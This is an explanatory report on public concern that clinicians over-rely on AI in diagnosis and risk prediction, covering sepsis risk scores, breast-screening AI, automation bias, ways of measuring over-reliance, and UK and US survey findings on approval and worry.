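# Public concern about clinicians relying on AI over their own judgement in diagnosis and risk prediction

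## How AI tools advise clinicians and what over-reliance means

Hospitals have used computer programs to predict illness for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) has expanded their uses, and they now mark suspicious areas on scans, estimate a patient's chance of developing a disease, and suggest possible causes of symptoms. Many people approve of such tools but worry that doctors will rely on them instead of their own judgement. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the research on AI in diagnosis and argues that an accurate model does not by itself make the clinicians who use it more accurate. Their accuracy depends on how they respond to its output, both when it is right and when it is wrong, so the software's accuracy does not settle whether the worry is justified.

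AI advice means any output from such a tool that a clinician sees: a flag on an image, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a written recommendation. Professional judgement is the clinician's own assessment, formed from training, examination and knowledge of the patient.

### Three kinds of tool

Image-reading tools analyse a scan or live video and flag places that look abnormal. Breast screening is a well-tested example. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), or to screening in which radiologists worked with AI support. Similar software runs during a colonoscopy and highlights possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Such a flag marks a spot but doesn't include a conclusion, and the clinician can easily check it by looking at the spot.

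A risk score is an estimated probability that a patient has or will develop a condition, which software calculates from the measurements and history in the patient's records. A much-studied example is the sepsis model from Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and more patients die when treatment is delayed, so hospitals want early warning.

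Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, answer written questions in prose. A doctor can describe a patient in ordinary words and get back a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some using only ordinary reference sources and others also using OpenAI's GPT-4. The model produces a fluently worded conclusion, and Sánchez notes that checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis unaided.

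### From patient data to an alert

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an early tool that computed the probability of severe sepsis in emergency department patients from five measurements: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, white blood cell count and average blood pressure. The tool sent an alert if the probability reached 5%. In a typical hospital, a nurse or doctor who receives such an alert goes to the patient, may order blood tests, and decides whether to start antibiotics.

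The 5% line is a threshold that people choose. At 5%, the tool caught 76.4% of the cases and produced about 9.6 false alerts a day. At 4%, it would have caught 79.0% and produced about 11.2. Every setting involves this trade-off, so a hospital has to decide how many false alerts it will accept for each extra case the tool catches.

Epic's model works on the same principle with far more data. Its current version, released in November 2022, uses age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It adds up the results of many small decision trees to produce one score, and it learns from local patient data. Version 1 was a simpler formula with fixed weights.

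Sensitivity and specificity describe how a tool performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the tool raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises no alert. When outside researchers tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, they measured a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and 12% of alerts were correct. Together, these figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis.

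| Per 1,000 patients | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Even with a specificity of 83%, the tool produces about seven false alarms for every true one, because far more patients do not have sepsis than do. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, the same tool would produce about 3 true alerts and 168 false ones. The absence of an alert was barely reassuring, since 44 of the 819 patients who triggered none had sepsis, or about 5%, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

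Version 2 of the sepsis model is much better than version 1 at separating patients with sepsis from those without it. Researchers often summarise this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Version 1 had an AUC of 0.63. For version 2, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* gives values between 0.82 and 0.92, from 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, though most alerts were still false.

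The share of sepsis alerts that are false depends on whether one counts patients or individual predictions, because the software recalculates the score during a hospital stay and can flag the same patient repeatedly. At one alert threshold, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. About 4% of the individual predictions above that threshold were correct, which is roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The second count is probably closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience if every prediction above the threshold set off an alarm.

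### Why a wrong risk score is hard to notice

If software circles a harmless shadow on a mammogram, a radiologist can look at the shadow and disagree. A clinician can't check a risk score this way, because it concerns an event that may not have happened yet. One patient's outcome can't show that the score was wrong either. Of patients with a 10% risk, nine in ten should stay healthy and one in ten should fall ill, so either outcome is compatible with the score.

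Suppose a tool gives a group of patients a 10% risk of falling ill when the true risk is 20%. A doctor who sees ten of them should expect two to fall ill, but in more than a third of such groups, one or none will by chance. The doctor would expect the same result if the score were correct. Over 1,000 patients, the gap between 100 cases and 200 would be obvious, but no doctor at the bedside keeps that tally. Treatment also makes the score harder to check, because if the doctor acts on a warning and the patient stays well, the warning may have been false or the treatment may have worked.

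Hundreds of US hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model before anyone evaluated it independently, and its weakness went unrecognised in routine use. Sánchez says this is because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge whether a score fits a whole population.

A score can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues audited a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, with past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm missed many Black patients who needed help. The algorithm worked as trained, and no user could have seen the fault in an individual score.

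Someone therefore has to check the records in bulk. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024, up from 63% in 2023.

Some errors on scans are also hard to catch right away. A radiologist can easily inspect an area that the software wrongly flags, but a cancer that both miss may come to light only months later. The MASAI researchers therefore also counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

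### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

A clinician who receives AI advice can follow it or reject it, and the advice can be right or wrong.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance means following AI advice that the clinician should have rejected. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that would have been better to follow. Counting only one of these errors can make a bad habit look good. For example, a doctor who ignores all AI advice never over-relies on it, but under-relies whenever the advice should have been followed.

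The words "should have" matter, especially for risk scores. An alert from version 1 of the sepsis model meant a 12% chance of sepsis. A doctor who responds by examining the patient and ordering a blood test has acted sensibly, even though about seven in eight such patients will turn out not to have sepsis. Starting powerful antibiotics because of the alert alone, in a patient who looks well and has normal tests, would be a better example of over-reliance. The fair standard is what the clinician could have known at the time, and the outcome is only a rough guide to that.

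Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen appear to have relied too little on AI. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software that analysed live calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who didn't. They seem to have largely disregarded the software. Nobody has studied why, but many alerts were false and none came with an explanation, so dispatchers had no good way to tell which to believe. Sending an ambulance needlessly would also have made it unavailable to another patient.

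### Automation bias

Researchers studying how people work with automated systems in aircraft first described automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and to neglect evidence against it. Others later documented the same tendency in clinicians using decision-support software.

Automation bias leads to two types of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes in clinical work. A commission error is a wrong action that someone takes because the tool advised it. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a fire warning lit up, even though every other instrument reads normal. An omission error is a failure to notice or act because the tool gave no warning, as when a pilot overlooks a falling fuel gauge because no warning lit up.

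Breast screening experiments have produced both kinds of error fairly easily. To test for errors of commission, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, and even very experienced readers often followed the wrong rating. Errors of omission appeared in an eye-tracking study of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). On examinations where the software had failed to mark a cancer, they detected fewer cancers than they did unaided.

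Automation bias is a tendency in a person and one possible cause of over-reliance, which describes what happened in a particular case. A clinician can also follow wrong advice out of haste or ignorance of the condition. Some of the effect of wrong advice may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

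### Why agreement does not show over-reliance

A hospital that finds from its logs that doctors accept most of a tool's suggestions has little proof of over-reliance, since the doctors and the tool may simply both be good at the job. For example, a doctor and a tool that each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, with unrelated mistakes, will agree on about 82 cases even if the doctor never sees the tool's answers. They will both be right on about 81 cases and both be wrong on about 1.

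Low agreement between clinicians and an AI tool is just as ambiguous. If 88% of a tool's alerts are false, a ward that overrides most of them may be acting correctly. Sánchez suggests that hospitals try tracking how often clinicians override AI advice as a safety signal, but says the idea still needs testing.

To detect over-reliance, researchers need cases with a known correct answer, including some where the AI's advice is wrong, and they need to know what clinicians would have decided without the advice. One way to find out is to have each clinician record an answer before seeing the advice, then let them change it. The researchers can then count how often clinicians change a right answer to a wrong one, and how often the reverse happens. But recording an answer first may make clinicians stick to it more than they would in ordinary practice.

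Researchers can also have the same clinicians judge the same cases twice, once with the tool and once without, far enough apart that they forget the first round. The eye-tracking study did this. Alternatively, researchers can randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the tool, as Goh and colleagues did.

Measuring over-reliance requires comparing clinicians who receive incorrect advice with clinicians who receive none, not just with those who receive correct advice. If doctors scored 70% unaided and 85% with correct advice, and completely ignored incorrect advice, those given incorrect advice would score 15 points lower than those given correct advice, even though nobody had been misled.

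Experimenters also tend to plant many more errors than a tool in clinical use would make, because a realistic error rate would require a very large number of cases. Their results therefore show how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but not how often they receive it in a real clinic.

### How widely clinicians use AI in 2026

Clinicians currently use AI mostly for administrative or informational tasks. Fewer use it for diagnosis, but that number is growing. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 72% of US physicians said they used at least one AI application in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% combines awareness and use. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%)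 and documenting billing codes, charts or visits (28%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

Risk scores are more widespread than that last figure might suggest, because they run inside the hospital's record system and doctors may not think of an alert as "using AI". Chang and colleagues found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024, and about nine in ten of those used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Administrative uses grew fastest here as well. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year.

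Language models have spread more quickly than either. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study, published in October 2026, of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' medical questions. The service's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that about a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. It also notes that three of the study's authors work for the company. The usage figures are for the United States. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) reported that OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union and the UK in 2026.

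Reported AI use is lower elsewhere. Elsevier, a scientific publisher, surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026, and 49% used some AI tool for work, according to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*. The most detailed figures on UK general practitioners (GPs) come from 2025 and may already be out of date. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* shows that, among GPs who used AI and reported their tasks, 57% used it for notes and documentation and 28% for clinical decisions. Only 8% of all GPs surveyed used it for clinical decisions. When members of the public were asked to guess that share, the typical answer was 39%, according to King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026).

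## What surveys show about approval and worry

Most people in the UK think AI is useful for assessing cancer risk from a scan, but most also worry that doctors will rely on it too heavily. The clearest evidence comes from *How do people feel about AI?*, a late-2024 survey by two UK research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In the survey, 86% of respondents saw this use of AI as beneficial. Given a list of possible concerns, 64% chose that it would "cause doctors to rely too heavily on it rather than their professional judgements".

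### Benefits and concerns in the UK survey

The researchers invited 5,650 members of a panel that the National Centre for Social Research recruits by random selection, and 3,513 took part. Nearly all answered online, and 222 by telephone. Surveys often miss people with low incomes or few digital skills and people from Black and Asian backgrounds, so the researchers included extra people from these groups and then weighted the answers to match the UK population.

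Everyone answered questions about eight uses of AI, including driverless cars, police facial recognition and tools that assess who qualifies for welfare benefits. For each use, people rated how beneficial they thought it was and, separately, how much it concerned them. They could then tick as many specific benefits and concerns as they liked. These are the shares for AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan:

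| Benefit | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier detection of cancer | 85% | Doctors rely too heavily on it | 64% |
| Less human error | 64% | Hard to know who is responsible for a mistake | 50% |
| More accurate than a doctor | 46% | Hard to understand how it reaches a result | 41% |
| Less discrimination | 32% | Third parties could get personal information | 37% |
| Safer personal information | 9% | Unreliable, causing delays | 26% |
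| | | Less safe personal information | 25% |
| | | Less accurate than a doctor | 23% |
| | | Less effective for some groups | 21% |

Distrust of the tool's accuracy can't explain most of the worry about over-reliance. Twice as many respondents expected the tool to be more accurate than a doctor as expected it to be less so. Even if everyone who ticked "less accurate" also ticked over-reliance, 41% of all respondents would have ticked over-reliance but not "less accurate". Those respondents make up nearly two-thirds of everyone who ticked over-reliance. At least 10% of respondents must have ticked both "more accurate" and over-reliance, because the two shares add up to 110%.

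Those 10% weren't necessarily confused. A tool that makes fewer mistakes than a doctor still makes some, and a doctor who has stopped thinking independently won't catch them. People may also value a doctor's judgement for reasons other than accuracy, such as the doctor's knowledge of the patient. But leaving "less accurate" unticked is weak evidence of confidence in the tool, because about three in ten respondents ticked neither accuracy item, and many of them may have had no opinion.

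### How far a prepared list can measure worry

The 64% figure measures how many people recognised over-reliance as a concern when they saw it on a list, not how many would have thought of it themselves or how strongly they felt about it. Only 3% used the option to add a concern of their own. The wording may also have raised the 64% figure, because "too heavily" implies that something has gone wrong.

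The results also depend on which concerns each list included. The lists for welfare and loan decisions included the concern that AI would be less able than a professional to take account of individual circumstances. For welfare, 60% of respondents chose this item, and for loans 59% did, about as many as chose over-reliance. The cancer list had no such item, so some people who worried that software would overlook something particular about a patient may have ticked over-reliance as the nearest match.

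People worry about over-reliance outside medicine too. 60% chose a nearly identically worded concern about welfare officers, and 57% did so for both bank staff and the police. Opinions of the tools differed much more, with 91% seeing police facial recognition as beneficial but only 47% saying the same of welfare assessment. People seem to worry fairly generally about professionals deferring to software, and only slightly more often when the professional is a doctor.

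The researchers also calculated a net benefit score by subtracting each person's concern rating from their benefit rating, so a positive average means perceived benefit outweighs concern. Cancer risk assessment scored 1.34, the highest of the eight uses, compared with 0.38 for general-purpose language models and −0.56 for mental health chatbots.

Cancer risk assessment scored 1.58 in the previous wave, in 2022/23. Across the six uses of AI that appeared in both waves, people saw about as much benefit as before but were more concerned. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that this comparison is only indicative. The two waves had different respondents, the first left out Northern Ireland, and the second included the extra respondents from under-represented groups. Weighting should correct for much of this, but the drop of 0.24 could still partly reflect who answered.

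### What the 2026 surveys asked

Approval varied widely across surveys from 2026, largely because the questions differed. In March, King's College London asked 2,093 UK adults whether they supported the NHS using AI to help professionals with clinical decisions, such as diagnosing illness or deciding on treatments. Support (37%) and opposition (38%) were almost equal, but strong opponents (15%) outnumbered strong supporters (8%).

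The other three surveys are American. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports on the centre's June survey of 3,488 adults. Thompson's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) covers a survey of 5,330 adults by West Health, a group of non-profit organisations, and the polling company Gallup. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) describes a January poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University's medical centre.

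| Survey | What people responded to | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| King's College London | The NHS using AI to help professionals with clinical decisions | 37% |
| Pew Research Center | Their own doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments | 30% |
| Pew Research Center | AI making a diagnosis, alone or with a final human review | 50% |
| Pew Research Center | AI analysing medical scans, alone or with a final human review | 66% |
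| West Health-Gallup (Thompson) | AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that a doctor can override | 56% |
| West Health-Gallup (Thompson) | AI making medical decisions with no review by a doctor | 9% |
| Ohio State (HealthDay) | AI as part of their own care | 42% |

"Favourable" means "support" in the King's survey, "comfortable" in the Gallup survey and in Pew's question about people's own doctors, and "open to" in the other rows. A person can be open to something without being comfortable with it, so the rows don't form a ranking.

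### The named task

Openness to AI in medicine varies by task. In the Pew survey, 66% of respondents were open to AI analysing scans and 61% to it explaining lab results, but only 50% to it making a diagnosis. The same group answered all three questions, so differences between samples can't explain the gaps.

An earlier Pew survey, from 2022, found an even wider contrast. In it, 65% of U.S. adults said they would want AI to be used in their own skin cancer screening (Pew Research Center, *65% of U.S. adults say they would want AI to be used*, 2023), while two-thirds said they would not want it to help set the amount of pain medication they get (Pew Research Center, *Two-thirds of U.S. adults say they would not want AI*, 2023). Judging a photograph of a mole is a narrow visual task, whereas the right dose of a painkiller depends partly on how much pain someone reports, and patients may doubt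 that software would give their reports enough weight.

The task probably also explains much of the difference between the two UK surveys, in which 86% saw benefit and 37% expressed support. The first covered one specific use with an obvious advantage, earlier detection of cancer, while the second covered diagnosis, test results and treatment together. But a person can also consider a tool beneficial without supporting its use in the NHS, and 23% of the King's respondents chose a middle option, neither support nor opposition. The King's survey also took place 16 months later and used an online panel network, while the earlier one invited people from a randomly recruited panel. It is not known how much each of these differences contributes to the 49-point gap.

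### The presence of a doctor

Answers in these surveys depend most on whether a doctor can step in. In the Gallup survey, 56% were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change them, and 9% with AI making medical decisions that no doctor reviewed. For reviewing X-rays and similar images, 53% were comfortable if a doctor could override the AI and 13% if no doctor was involved. For medication decisions, the figures were 49% and 11%.

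Patients were about equally comfortable with the doctor making the decision about images with some help from AI (52%) and with AI making it if the doctor could overrule it (53%). They seem to care much more about who makes the final decision than about who makes the first assessment. That matters for over-reliance, because a doctor who starts from an AI decision has not had to form an independent view first.

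Clinicians underestimated this willingness. In a separate Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, only 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. Thompson calls this a 20-point gap, but 56% is the share of patients who were comfortable, whereas 36% is the share of clinicians who correctly guessed that most would be.

When Pew asked about AI making a diagnosis, 3% of respondents were open to it working alone, 47% were open to it if a human did a final review, and 41% were not open to it at all. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reported that 41% didn't want AI making a diagnosis on its own, but left out that this group rejected it even with a human review. Another 47% accepted it only with a review, so 88% in total didn't want AI diagnosing alone.

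Another question in the same Pew survey drew a much less favourable response, with 60% saying they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, and 30% saying they would be comfortable. At least one in ten respondents must therefore have been open to AI making a diagnosis but uncomfortable with their own doctor using it. This question did not mention a final review, included treatment, and concerned people's own care, any of which could have made responses less favourable.

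### The word "rely"

In a rough comparison of two Pew surveys, the same share of Americans were uncomfortable with a provider who "relied on" AI as with a doctor who "used" it. In 2022, Pew asked 11,004 Americans how they would feel if their healthcare provider "relied on" AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. IT-Online's *Americans uncomfortable with AI in healthcare* (2023) reports that 60% were uncomfortable and 39% comfortable. In 2026, Pew asked about a doctor who "used" AI, and 60% were again uncomfortable.

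The milder word made no apparent difference, but the 2026 results include a "not sure" answer, which 10% chose, while the two answers in 2022 covered 99% of respondents. Among people who took a side, the uncomfortable share rose from about 61% to 67%. Attitudes may have hardened over the four years and hidden any effect of the milder word. Researchers could settle the question only by showing each wording to a random half of the same sample, and none of these surveys did that with "rely".

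### Comparing AI with a tired doctor

In an experiment, researchers at King's College London asked people whether they would trust an AI system or a doctor more to get the right outcome in four medical tasks. Half the sample was asked about "a doctor", and the other half about a doctor "at the end of a long and busy shift". For predicting which patients are most at risk of a stroke, 58% of the first group trusted the doctor more, compared with 45% of the second.

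| Task | Trust a doctor more | Trust a tired doctor more | Trust AI more than a doctor | Trust AI more than a tired doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological therapy | 78% | 55% | 5% | 12% |
| Order of treatment in A&E | 65% | 50% | 10% | 16% |
| Predicting stroke risk | 58% | 45% | 13% | 18% |
| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 51% | 40% | 17% | 24% |

With about 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 or 5 points, so the description clearly affected the answers. People's trust in professional judgement depends partly on the state they imagine the professional to be in. When a survey refers only to "a doctor", people probably imagine someone alert and unhurried, which favours the doctor in the comparison.

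For stroke risk, trust in the tired doctor fell by 13 points, but trust in AI rose by only 5 and "both about the same" by 2. The share of people who gave none of these answers, presumably because they didn't know, rose by about 6 points. More than twice as many people still chose the tired doctor as chose AI. The question made people choose between the two, so it can't show how they would feel about a tired doctor who had AI advice, which is the more likely situation in a hospital.

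### Change over time

The trend in overall opinion is not entirely clear, but the Ohio State poll found a decline. The share of Americans open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, and the share who thought it could make healthcare more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. The margin of error was 3.5 points in 2026, so a 10-point fall is probably real. Ravi Tripathi, the medical centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes the decline to the usual cycle of excitement and disappointment with new technology and expects openness to recover within two to five years.

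Pew found almost no change on a different question. In 2022, 38% of Americans thought AI would lead to better health outcomes for patients and 33% thought it would lead to worse ones. In 2026, the figures were 37% and 36%. In *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, Vaidya (2026) draws on the Gallup survey to describe patients as growing more comfortable with AI making decisions. These results can all be true because the Gallup question mentioned a task and a doctor, while the Ohio State question mentioned neither.

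Some people who aren't open to AI in their care still use it for their own health decisions. In the Ohio State poll, 51% said they had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional, but only 42% were open to AI in their care, so at least 9% had used it this way without being open to it in their care. Some people may prefer to control the tool themselves. Similarly, in a survey for CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, 75% of respondents reported using AI, but 51% said AI made them trust healthcare less and only 12% said it made them trust healthcare more.

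Most people are also judging something they have never knowingly experienced. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 16% of Americans said a healthcare provider had used AI in their care, while 46% weren't sure. In the King's survey, 55% of people who hadn't knowingly seen a clinician use an AI chatbot in a consultation said it would make them uncomfortable. Of the 171 people who had seen it, 28% had felt uncomfortable and 54% comfortable. Experience may have reassured them, but clinicians may also be more open about using a chatbot when patients seem likely to accept it.

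### Differences between groups

Pew's overall figures on health outcomes barely changed between 2022 and 2026 because younger and older people's views shifted in opposite directions. The table shows the share of each age group that thought AI would make patients' health outcomes better or worse.

| Age | Better, 2022 | Worse, 2022 | Better, 2026 | Worse, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 44% | 29% | 31% | 45% |
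| 30–49 | 39% | 32% | 35% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 33% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| 65 and over | 34% | 33% | 42% | 26% |

In 2022, younger people were among the most open to their providers using AI, but they are now the least comfortable with it, according to Healthcare Dive. The King's survey also found an age gap in the UK, where 49% of people aged 18 to 24 opposed clinical use of AI, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't explain this gap, since 88% of the younger group had used an AI chatbot, compared with 46% of the older group. The younger group included only 222 people, so its figures could be off by several percentage points.

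Women are more wary than men in all three surveys that compare them. In the UK, more women than men opposed clinical use of AI (46% against 30%) and felt anxious about its safety and accuracy (46% against 31%). In Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 24% of women and 36% of men were comfortable with their doctor using AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that men were more likely than women to think benefits outweighed concerns for nearly every use of AI, even after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics.

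Income makes an even larger difference in the US, where 43% of upper-income adults and 22% of lower-income adults were comfortable with their doctor using AI. In the UK, people with low incomes also gave most uses of AI lower net benefit scores, and the difference remained when the researchers held the other characteristics constant. The researchers suggest that concerns about access and fairness may be responsible, but didn't test this.

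US and UK surveys found opposite patterns for education. In the US, 41% of people with a postgraduate degree were comfortable, compared with 25% of those with no more than a high school education. In the UK, graduates were less likely than others to think benefits outweighed concerns for most uses, including cancer risk assessment. Unlike the UK analysis, the US figures do not separate education from income. Graduates tend to earn more, so income may explain part of their greater comfort. The surveys also asked different questions, and the countries themselves may differ.

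In Pew's breakdown by ethnicity, Asian adults were the most comfortable with their doctor using AI (39%), followed by White (31%), Black (30%) and Hispanic adults (24%). The Asian figure covers English speakers only. Since 2022, the share who expect AI to worsen health outcomes has risen by 11 percentage points among Hispanic adults and 12 among Black adults. In the UK, Asian respondents saw more net benefit than others in most uses of AI, but not in cancer risk assessment. Black respondents saw less net benefit in most uses, though this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for other characteristics.

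These comparisons mostly concern general comfort and give little evidence about who worries specifically about over-reliance. The Ada Lovelace Institute does describe ethnic differences in that worry for police facial recognition, where 66% of Black respondents chose over-reliance as a concern, compared with 57% of the public. But only 198 Black people took part, and many Black people have reasons to be wary of police technology that don't apply to a cancer scan.

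### Whether approval and worry conflict

Most people who see a benefit in using AI for cancer scans also worry about over-reliance on it, so approval and worry do not come from two opposing camps. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 86% of people see a benefit and 64% worry about over-reliance, so between 50% and 64% must do both. The Institute has published its full dataset, so anyone could calculate the exact figure.

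Approval and worry also seem to vary independently. Concern about AI grew between 2022/23 and 2024, but perceived benefit stayed about the same. Worry about over-reliance by police was almost as common as worry about over-reliance by welfare officers, even though 91% saw the police tool as beneficial and fewer than half saw the welfare tool that way.

Many people are uneasy about clinical AI but do not oppose it. When King's College London asked people to pick the feeling closest to their own, 39% chose anxiety about safety and accuracy and 24% chose concern that healthcare would feel less human. Together they make up 63% of respondents, but only 38% opposed the NHS using AI for clinical decisions, so at least a quarter felt uneasy and still supported it or took no side.

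This question covered diagnosis and treatment in general, allowed only one answer, and didn't offer over-reliance as an option. Someone who fears that a doctor will miss the software's mistakes could reasonably have chosen anxiety about safety. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that few people doubt the accuracy of AI on cancer scans.

People also expect AI to improve some parts of healthcare and damage others. In the King's survey, 42% thought it would improve the quality of care over the next ten years and 25% thought it would make care worse, but 49% expected it to harm patients' relationships with the people who treat them. In Pew's survey of Americans, 29% thought AI would make diagnoses more accurate and 24% thought less accurate, while 47% expected relationships between patients and doctors to get worse and 10% expected them to get better.

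The differences between age groups show especially clearly that people can approve of clinical AI and still want human review. Britons aged 65 and over were more willing to have AI in the NHS than those aged 18 to 24, who were the most opposed to clinical AI. But 47% of the older group said a professional would always have to review AI's decisions, compared with only 21% of the younger group.

Many people's approval of AI depends on doctors still using their own judgement, which is also what they worry about losing. The 56% of Americans who were comfortable with AI decisions were thinking of a doctor who could change those decisions. A doctor who could overrule the tool but had stopped questioning it would meet that condition formally but not in practice. None of these surveys asked whether people would still approve if they learned that doctors rarely questioned the AI's advice.

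## The case for putting the clinician's own judgement first

Patients who worry about over-reliance mostly want doctors to use AI and keep questioning it. Researchers spoke to cardiac patients, clinicians and developers for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, and the patients raised this worry much more than the others. One said it would be easy to drift into thinking the machine is correct, and that the challenge would be to "always, always keep that open mind". Another asked what a hospital would do if the AI crashed. A third wanted doctors to "use the two together" so they could still fall back on their own skills.

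Hospitals sometimes lose access to their computer systems. *Medical Practitioners’ Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a hospital in western China where a construction crew cut the optical cable, and staff could no longer retrieve patients' registrations or prescribe medicine. Practitioners there pointed out that if the hospital had handed diagnosis over to software, nobody could make a decision during such a failure.

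### What people mean by professional judgement

People want to know how much their doctor relies on AI. *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* (Lewis, Groarke and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,518 UK adults to write in their own words what would help them support AI in cancer diagnosis. One man wanted to know "how much doctors rely on the technology". A 26-year-old woman wanted assurance that doctors wouldn't miss fatal diagnoses by relying on AI alone. In *Cultural variation in trust and acceptability of artificial intelligence diagnostics for dementia*, members of one discussion group worried most about newly qualified staff, who might let the software write the report instead of exercising clinical judgement. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that future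 doctors would not question AI results.

People raise the same concern when they have time to discuss the subject. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) reviewed surveys, interviews and nine deliberative processes, in which members of the public discuss an issue in depth before reaching a view. People objected most to AI replacing human judgement in decisions with serious consequences, replacing compassion in care, or making moral judgements that depend on "soft factors like trust or opportunity".

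Patients who have thought about AI in their own treatment tend to want both AI and a clinician involved. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* summarises interviews with 20 knee-replacement patients, who wanted personalised risk information from AI but expected it to work closely with their clinicians. Ten patients in Denmark were willing to share their health data for AI in general practice, provided it supported their GP and did not replace them.

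In these accounts, a doctor who uses professional judgement notices things about a patient that nobody has recorded, questions a result that doesn't fit, and can still make a diagnosis when the computer is down. The interview studies are small, so they are better evidence of why people worry than of how many do. But the reasons people give can still be assessed as arguments, and some are stronger than others.

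### The tool may miss what is particular to a patient

A prediction tool learns from many past patients and may miss important ways in which some new patients differ from them. A doctor who knows the patient might notice these differences, and if so, the doctor's judgement should come first when a patient is unusual. Many clinicians share this concern. *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in patient care*, a systematic review, describes fears that AI can't handle complex cases, social context or rare "corner cases".

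Psychologists call the patients' version of this concern uniqueness neglect, the belief that AI is less able than a human to account for a person's characteristics and circumstances. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) proposed in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* that this belief is the main reason people avoid medical AI. In their experiments, people were less likely to use a service if AI provided it, and would pay more to switch from AI to an equally good human than from the human to AI.

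In several further experiments, Longoni and colleagues linked this reluctance to people's sense of being unique. It was stronger in people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were choosing for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

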